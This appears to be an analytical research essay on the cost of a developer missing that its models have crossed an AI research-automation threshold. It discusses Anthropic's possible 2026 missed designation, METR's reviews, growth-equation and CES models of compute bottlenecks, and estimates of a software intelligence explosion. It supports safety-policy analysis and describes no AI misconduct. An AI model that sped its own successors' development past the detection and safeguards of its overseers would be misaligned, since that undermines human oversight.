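# Compute and experiment bottlenecks and the cost of missing AI research automation

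## What a missed designation is and why research bottlenecks affect its cost

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and when they do enough of this work, AI research speeds up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat a large speedup as a danger because models could improve faster than people can test and secure them. Each company has published a safety policy that sets a capability threshold for AI research and calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

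Such a policy depends on the developer noticing that a model has reached the threshold. A developer that fails to notice will keep using the model, which may help build stronger successors, so the error does more harm the longer it lasts. Sceptics answer that research needs computing power ("compute") and time as well as thought, and that a shortage of either would keep the harm small. The size of the harm and how it grows with delay depend on how far the sceptics are right.

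A *designation* is a developer's formal finding that a model has reached a threshold the developer has set. A *missed designation* is a false negative, in which a model has reached the threshold but the developer has not found that it has. The *detection delay* is the time between the model reaching the threshold and the developer recognising it. Anthropic may have missed a designation in 2026. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two, which left its models below its threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement with access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging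 Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote on 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. If the July models had in fact crossed it, the August judgement was a missed designation and the detection delay was at least 118 days.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Using the report's own figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still lean towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. This is therefore only a possible miss.

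### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring still greater acceleration. A doubling that came from more staff or more compute would not count. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that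 a doubling of researchers' productivity would not count either, because twice the input to research need not produce twice the progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated to its second version in April 2025, grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. The company does not deploy a High model until safeguards have made the risk small enough, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical model during development as well. For AI self-improvement, a model is High if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. As a sign of this, OpenAI accepts either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a measured acceleration far steeper than Anthropic's,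 in which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework contains no criterion for "superhuman research-scientist", which leaves the company wide discretion over when an agent counts as one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has a level of each type. Its automation level describes an ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Its acceleration level describes a result: the developer has used the model in AI development, and progress has sped up substantially compared with historical rates. This result becomes visible only after the research behind it has happened, which affects the cost of a missed designation.

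Research can continue after a designation. At its threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to undertake ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. The company may pause development, but its plan for this threshold does not require it to. The harm from a missed designation is therefore the progress that a developer makes before the stronger safeguards are in place.

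### What Anthropic has found so far

Anthropic has had difficulty applying its own threshold since at least February 2026. That month, it found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic's risk report from the same month argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim.

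Estimates of the acceleration then rose. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work with internal data, found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An estimate based only on released models would therefore have missed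 some of the acceleration.

METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They attributed about 80% of it to AI, but called that share very uncertain. They also said 1.9 might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. They saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said they had no confidence in that conclusion, having changed their minds about it several times. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

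The newest findings come from two Anthropic documents, both of which Zinner quotes in his newsletter. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the filing of 10 November, it declares the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The two findings are compatible because the acceleration route covers expected as well as observed doubling. But the designation is a forecast, and Anthropic has not published which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

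In its 26 October filing, Anthropic also warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later, it added that this had already happened to it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also records this change, based on TechCrunch's reporting. Detection is delayed because benchmark scores show a faster trend only once the new models exist, after the faster research has taken place.

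### Compute, software and hardware

How much research can happen during a delay depends partly on how a developer uses its chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses. *Experimental compute* is used to test research ideas, for instance by training a small model to see whether a new method beats the old one. *Training compute* is used to produce the models a developer will release or use. *Inference compute* is used to run trained models, including AI systems doing research. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so a chip running an AI researcher can't test that researcher's ideas at the same time.

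AI progress comes from hardware, when developers train on more or better chips, and from software, when they get more out of the chips they have. The usual measure of software progress is *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months, based on the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

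In an example from Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their product, the "effective" scale of training, rises ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold rise. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one. A developer that doubles its overall pace without faster growth in compute has therefore more than doubled the speed of its software research.

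### Why a miss might compound

A model at the threshold adds *cognitive labour*, the thinking work of research, whether people or AI systems do it. More cognitive labour raises algorithmic efficiency faster, higher efficiency yields a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model supplies more cognitive labour. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each model also arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to check it before it starts work on its successor. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished at least two more training runs on unreleased models between July and November 2026, the period of the possible miss, with one in August or September and one in September or October. If the July models were over the threshold, the error had reached at least two further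 models by November. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, meaning how much each addition of research effort raises efficiency.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the wait on 30 November, although he had recommended 60 to 90 days.

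### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can accept all the evidence of *research uplift*, the increase in research output that comes from using AI, and still deny that the increase leads to further increases. METR researchers who worked on the economic paper list several ways an acceleration could die out, including shortages of data, experiments, and compute for training or inference. The argument has four premises when applied to a missed designation.

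1. **Compute is fixed over the period that matters.** A detection delay lasts weeks or months, while data centres take longer to plan, build and power. Whatever an unrecognised capability achieves in that time, it achieves on chips that the developer already has or will soon receive.
2. **Research needs experiments, which cognitive labour cannot replace.** More and cleverer AI researchers can propose more ideas, but someone has to test them, and each test uses compute. Once the chips are fully occupied, additional thinking adds little.
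3. **Each round of improvement waits for a training run.** A better algorithm does not make the AI researchers any better until the developer has trained a new model with it. The length of a run therefore limits how many times the loop can turn before the developer notices.
4. **Some research work still needs people.** AI systems may lack, for example, the "taste" to judge which questions deserve an experiment. If they speed up everything else, the work that remains with people sets the pace.

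The conclusion is that undetected uplift adds a limited amount of progress and does not compound.

The first two premises together limit the pace of research. Both are needed, because a developer that could either buy more chips immediately or do without experiments would avoid this limit. The third concerns time and would slow the loop even if compute were plentiful. The fourth would hold research back even with unlimited compute and instant training, for as long as it remained true.

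Suppose that AI doubles the pace of progress, which then holds steady, and that the developer takes four months to recognise the change. In those months the developer makes eight months' worth of progress at the old pace, four more than it would have made without AI. Each further four months of delay adds another four months' worth. If the pace instead keeps rising while the developer remains unaware, each four months of delay adds more than the last.

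## When AI-assisted research speeds itself up

Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds up research. But each improvement also leaves fewer easy ones to find, so further progress is harder. The pace of research keeps rising only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

### The growth equation

Economists have long studied this balance in other industries. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, its equation is:

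dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is research effort and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, meaning its improvement as a proportion of the current level:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time often pursue the same ideas, so twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort raises the growth rate by about 52%. The value of 0.6 comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which the research organisation Forethought tries to simulate what happens after AI takes over AI research.

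The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so if their effort stays constant, growth slows as efficiency rises. At a β of 0.25, which fits Forethought's median assumptions, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 16%. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to maintain steady growth.

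For AI, too, growth stays steady only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. In the equation, growth is steady when efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, or r. Researchers can estimate r from the growth rates of efficiency and effort. For example, if efficiency grows steadily and doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

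As long as people do all the research, a high r alone does not make progress accelerate. Better algorithms do not create more human researchers, and if the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows for any positive β.

### When the loop accelerates

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, and that no other input is scarce. When efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. This assumes that better software cuts the cost of running a model as much as the cost of training one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months. With R proportional to A, the growth equation becomes:

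growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table gives the length of successive doublings in days, with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of 100 days.

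| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 120 | 100 | 93 |
| Third | 143 | 100 | 87 |
| Fourth | 171 | 100 | 81 |
| Fifth | 204 | 100 | 76 |
| Tenth | 497 | 100 | 54 |
| Total for all ten | 2,534 | 1,000 | 747 |

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. This takes two years if r is 1.2 and almost seven if r is 0.7. The difference is small at first, since the second doubling takes 93 days at the higher r and 120 at the lower. A developer watching only the first few months could easily mistake one case for the other.

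Only the column for 1.2 shows a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour or compute. When better software on fixed hardware drives such an acceleration, Forethought and others call it a *software intelligence explosion*. Taken literally, the equation makes the doublings in the last column shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 1,493 days. Real software must have some limit, so Forethought makes r fall with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. With its median assumptions, progress speeds up at first and then begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

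The acceleration could also end well before any general ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI is good at improving some parts of model training and poor at improving others. Suppose that two parts each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that part's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

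### Speed-ups when r is below 1

An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but it still allows a large *one-off speed-up*, a rise in the pace of research that does not cause further rises. Forethought's median guess is that full automation would make software research eight times as fast as it has been recently. Forethought puts the recent doubling time of software at three months, so the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days. With r at 0.7 and λ at 0.6, each later doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. The developer would still complete about 11 doublings in the first year, compared with four at the old pace. The pace would take more than 13 months to fall back to its old level.

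In the first four months, the developer would achieve about five doublings more than at the old pace. The next four months would add another 1.6, and the four after that only 0.6. The developer would therefore miss more of this extra progress the longer it took to detect the change, but each further month of delay would add less. With a four-month delay, it would already have missed most of the first year's extra progress.

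That calculation holds compute fixed. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* lets compute keep growing at a constant rate. It follows a point by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automation would speed up AI progress even without an explosion. Davidson identifies two causes. One is that growing compute would increase both the number and the quality of AI researchers, probably faster than companies can hire people. The other is the feedback loop. If a gain in efficiency supplies enough cognitive labour to produce a further gain r times as large, that gain produces another r² times as large as the first, and so on. The series sums to 1/(1−r), which doubles the pace at an r of 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at 0.9. Here r must measure the returns to cognitive labour alone, since the loop supplies more labour but no more chips.

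When compute is growing, the pace settles at the higher level instead of declining. Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute for the other half, overall progress would become 2.1 times as fast. Even without self-sustaining acceleration, that would be enough to meet the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, though not necessarily its other conditions.

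### How large r is

Published estimates of r differ mainly in what they count as research effort and as progress. Eth and Davidson compare growth in the number of human researchers with several measures of efficiency, which vary widely. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, they cite an estimate that efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

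Estimates of r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, can be too high if they count only researchers, because experimental compute grew as well. Suppose the number of researchers doubles, experimental compute quadruples, and efficiency doubles one and a half times. If we attribute the whole gain to the researchers, r is 1.5, and automation should lead to explosive progress. But if labour and compute matter equally, total research effort also doubled one and a half times, so r is only 1. Even 1 is too high for predicting progress when compute is fixed, because doubling labour then raises total effort by only half a doubling, which makes the returns to labour alone 0.5.

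The discount may need to be larger still. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If companies spend efficiently, a small percentage increase in an input raises output in proportion to that input's share of spending. A total r of 1 would then leave returns to labour of only about 0.33.

Forethought's estimate of 1.2 is for labour alone, after a discount for compute. It starts from computer vision, where it considers the data best and where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. It then makes five adjustments:

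- It doubles the figure to 2.8, because efficient training gives a developer more capable AI researchers as well as more of them.
- It raises the result to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting.
- It cuts this to about 3 because experimental compute would no longer be growing.
- It reduces it again to 1.7, since researchers have so far been able to pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware and would lose that chance on fixed chips.
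- It subtracts 0.5, to reach 1.2, because it expects returns to worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits.

Forethought's cut from 4 to 3 to account for compute is a weak point. Its equation gives labour half the weight in research effort, so if experimental compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, removing compute's contribution should halve the figure to 2. Applying the later adjustments to 2 gives about 0.8, which would rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought chose the smaller cut because it thinks the most important experiments use nearly as much compute as the largest training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so researchers could not run many more such experiments than before. If this is right, compute contributed less to past progress than its growth suggests, and labour accounts for more of it.

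To reflect its uncertainty, Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal proportional steps. This puts about 60% of the probability above 1, which is why Forethought claims that progress would probably accelerate after full automation. The 60% figure depends more on Forethought's judgement about the median and width of the range than on direct measurement.

Forethought also defines progress more broadly than training efficiency. It counts software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This suits a model of the feedback loop, but it requires a guess about how many average researchers a smarter one is worth. Forethought drew on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested that a doubling of training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and on studies of human productivity,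 which suggested 2.5.

### Simulating full automation

Forethought ran many simulations with different values for r and its other assumptions. Each begins when a developer replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies cognitive labour by 900, but Forethought estimates that it makes software research only about 15 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by the square root of 30, about 5.5, because experimental compute stays the same and has half the weight. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because they also duplicate one another's work.

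In a survey that Forethought cites, five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20. Forethought converts their typical answer into a tenfold speed-up for software. Its own estimate is more cautious, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

The simulation results are in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, from software and compute combined. At least three years of progress occurred within one calendar year in 57% of runs, and at least ten in 18%. Since compute was fixed, three years of overall progress required six years of software progress. Reaching that in one year did not always require an explosion, because at an r of exactly 1, an initial speed-up of at least six times would be enough.

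The results for shorter periods are more relevant to a missed designation. Within four months, roughly the length of Anthropic's possible detection delay, 41% of the simulation runs produced at least three years of progress and 12% produced at least ten years. But these figures apply only after full automation, so we can infer little from them about a model that has doubled the pace of research while people still do much of the work.

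Two further assumptions push Forethought's estimate towards faster progress. It assumes that people never pause the research to understand a development or check its safety. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so additional labour always helps somewhat, however scarce compute becomes. But holding compute constant is conservative, since developers would probably keep adding chips. Forethought's estimate of the distance to the limits of software, 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, involves a good deal of guesswork. Forethought advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

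### A calibration with 2026 data

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough with the AI systems that developers use today. These systems do not do all the research, so the authors cannot assume that a doubling of efficiency doubles research effort. They split the loop into three steps instead, and it is self-sustaining if:

(returns to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

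The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of 2.7 (one natural-log unit), or about 4.5 points for each doubling. The paper assumes that a proportional improvement in algorithms raises the score as much as the same proportional increase in compute.

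They set the returns to research at 1 because they take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year and assume that research effort does too, as both staff and chips have been growing at about that rate. The condition then becomes 1 × (rise in effort per point) × 6.5 > 1, so each additional point on the index must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this model the loop at Anthropic would be self-sustaining if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

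The paper then estimates how much each point has raised productivity so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, which is below the threshold.

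The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the authors acknowledge. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2% to 4%. Research effort also grows less than people's productivity, because research uses compute as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by about 59%, or 3% per point.

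Different assumptions could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of algorithmic progress that covers only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They also list two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold growth a year. If research effort still triples each year, tenfold growth would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the lower estimates of the gain would not. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so total effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

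The 9% is also an average, and the authors expect the value of each point to rise. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were of little use for research. If the fourfold gain came entirely from the last nine of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth 15%, which is the threshold. Recent models could therefore have already reached the threshold even though the average is below it.

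Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that falls short of the threshold could make progress much faster. At 9% per point, the three steps multiply to about 0.56. With that figure, Davidson's formula gives a pace about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, provided that other inputs keep growing steadily. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast is therefore compatible with a one-off speed-up, but it would also fit the early months of a self-sustaining acceleration. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure how much each new model adds to research effort, and no company has published that figure.

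## How fixed compute could limit the speed of research

Forethought assumes in its simulations that more cognitive labour always speeds up research, even if the developer adds no chips. Sceptics reply that extra labour adds little once the chips are fully occupied. The more that additional or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, the later a developer reaches that point.

### The production function

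Economists describe such trade-offs with the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function, which relates the output of a factory or a country to its labour and capital. For AI research, the output is research effort, the R in the growth equation, and the inputs are experimental compute (K) and cognitive labour (L):

R = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is 0, neither can replace the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ L^(1−γ), which is the version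 in Forethought's simulations. Some economists write the exponent (σ−1)/σ as ρ, which makes σ = 1/(1−ρ).

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and today's amount of each is 1. Compute stays at 1 while AI adds labour. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). Ten times the labour gives 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times the research effort. A hundred times the labour gives 1/0.505, or about 1.98 times. However much labour the developer adds, the compute term stays at 0.5, so research effort never reaches twice today's level.

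The table gives research effort relative to today for this and three higher values of σ.

| Cognitive labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no maximum |

Moderate differences in σ matter little until labour has grown a lot. With ten times the labour, a σ of 0.71 gives 2.4 times the research effort and a σ of 1 gives 3.2 times, so a developer could easily mistake one for the other. With a million times the labour, they give 5.6 times and 1,000 times the effort. A σ near 0 stops the gains almost immediately. At 0.1, unlimited labour would add only 8% to research effort, and the first doubling of labour would supply nearly all of that.

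A larger weight on compute, γ, lowers the maximum, which equals (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)). If companies spend efficiently, γ is compute's current share of research spending. The estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of frontier models suggests that γ is about two-thirds. The maximum then falls from 32 to 7.6 if σ is 0.83, and from 5.7 to 2.8 if σ is 0.71.

These are limits on research effort. The *maximum speed-up* is the pace that research would approach, relative to today, with unlimited cognitive labour and fixed compute. In the growth equation, that pace depends on R^λ, where R is research effort and λ allows for duplicated effort. With λ at 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort speeds up research eightfold, and a 5.7-fold rise speeds it up 2.8 times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) instead treats the limit on effort as equal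 to the maximum speed-up.

METR's findings at Anthropic provide a rough check on the lowest values of σ. If software and compute each account for half of normal progress and only software has sped up, then overall progress that is 1.9 times as fast implies software progress that is 2.8 times as fast. That is more than a σ of 0.5 allows with equal weights. But the low end of METR's range is 1.3, which implies only 1.6 for software, and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. The evidence therefore counts against a σ of 0.5 but doesn't rule it out.

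### When fixed compute rules out an explosion

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the CES function into the growth equation. As in the earlier case of full automation, the number of AI researchers rises with algorithmic efficiency while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on σ, on the returns to research (r) and on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

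| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |
| σ exactly 1 | (1−γ) × r > 1 |
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |

When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort has a maximum, so additional AI researchers eventually contribute almost nothing. The growth rate then depends only on whether ideas get harder or easier to find as software improves, and growth explodes only if they get easier (β < 0). Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI.

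When σ is exactly 1, adding labour can raise research effort without limit, but growth explodes only if r times labour's weight is above 1. That requires an r above 2 if labour and compute have equal weights, or above 3 if labour's weight is a third. Forethought's median estimate of 1.2 is for labour alone, so with equal weights it corresponds to an r of 2.4 for labour and compute together.

When σ is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce compute. At a σ of 2, 100 times the labour gives 30 times the effort, compared with 10 times at a σ of 1. The weight on compute stops mattering in the long run, so an explosion only requires r to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion possible in this case, though the evidence on r is mixed. Using regressions, they estimate σ to be either well above 1 or near 0, depending on how they measure compute.

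These conditions describe where growth ends up, which may be far beyond any detection delay. For shorter periods, it is more useful to ask whether progress is accelerating at a given moment. If a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by s per cent, progress accelerates as long as s × r is greater than 1. At a σ of 1, s is always equal to the weight on labour. Below 1, it shrinks as labour becomes more abundant. With equal weights and fixed compute, the r needed for acceleration is 1 + L^((1−σ)/σ), which gives these values:

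| Cognitive labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 7.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 17 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

With an r of 2.4, progress would keep accelerating if σ were 1. At a σ of 0.83, the acceleration would end once labour had grown about fivefold, and at 0.71 once it had slightly more than doubled. Even so, full automation in Forethought's simulations multiplies cognitive labour by 900, which would raise research effort about tenfold at a σ of 0.83. Progress would then slow from that faster pace, because further acceleration would require an r of 4.9. A σ slightly below 1 can therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration but still allow a large one-off speed-up. This conclusion assumes that better software adds only to labour and does not reduce the compute that experiments need.

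### The argument from manufacturing

Without a reliable measurement of σ for AI research, some sceptics have borrowed a value from other industries. One example is *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI had earlier judged a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. It now thinks this assumption is most likely wrong and that research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields it examined, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but concedes that it does not show the extent to which thinking could replace them.

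To fill that gap, Epoch AI uses a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. Epoch AI argues that at that value, an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought could not tell how Epoch AI arrived at the tenfold figure, so it reconstructs the argument from the maximum speed-up, which is about six at a σ of 0.71 with equal weights. The condition for acceleration can also lead to Epoch AI's conclusion. Starting from today's level of labour, progress at a σ of 0.71 stops accelerating before efficiency has improved tenfold unless r is above 3.5. Epoch AI's claim is therefore reasonable if it refers to acceleration and the σ value from manufacturing is right. Efficiency would still improve after acceleration stops, but more and more slowly.

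Epoch AI also points out that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have taken over much of researchers' work without causing an explosion, which suggests that the remaining work held research back. The evidence from coding tools is weaker now that METR has found a marked acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Epoch AI calls all its evidence low-quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, but it concludes that an explosion should count as unlikely by default.

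Manufacturing is one of several possible comparisons. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, those values imply maximum speed-ups of about 2 to 100 times, so the estimated maximum depends largely on which industry is used.

### How well the comparison holds

Forethought doubts that any of these estimates is a good guide. Most cover short periods, measuring how much more a firm produces a year or so after it hires workers, with its machines unchanged. Estimates of σ over longer periods are higher, and a value of 1 fits long-run growth well. Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms eventually invent production methods that make better use of whatever they have in abundance. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, which would bring σ close to 1 almost from the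 start.

A sceptic can reply that new ways of doing research also need testing, which uses compute no matter how fast the researchers think. Long-run growth is also a poor guide to what happens when compute is fixed, because economies have added machines as well as workers over the decades. For a detection delay of a few months, the short-run estimates may be more relevant.

Forethought also offers a thought experiment in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do the mathematics of a neural network in their heads, and so need no compute for experiments. It does not suggest that this is practical. Because the researchers run on chips, they would use far more compute to imagine an experiment than to run it.

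Another objection is that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient. But the error could be in either direction, because bottlenecks may also tighten over time. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula, because researchers have little understanding of how much greater intelligence helps or how AI systems differ from people. This uncertainty matters less for a missed designation than for an explosion, because labour may have grown only severalfold by the time the developer notices.

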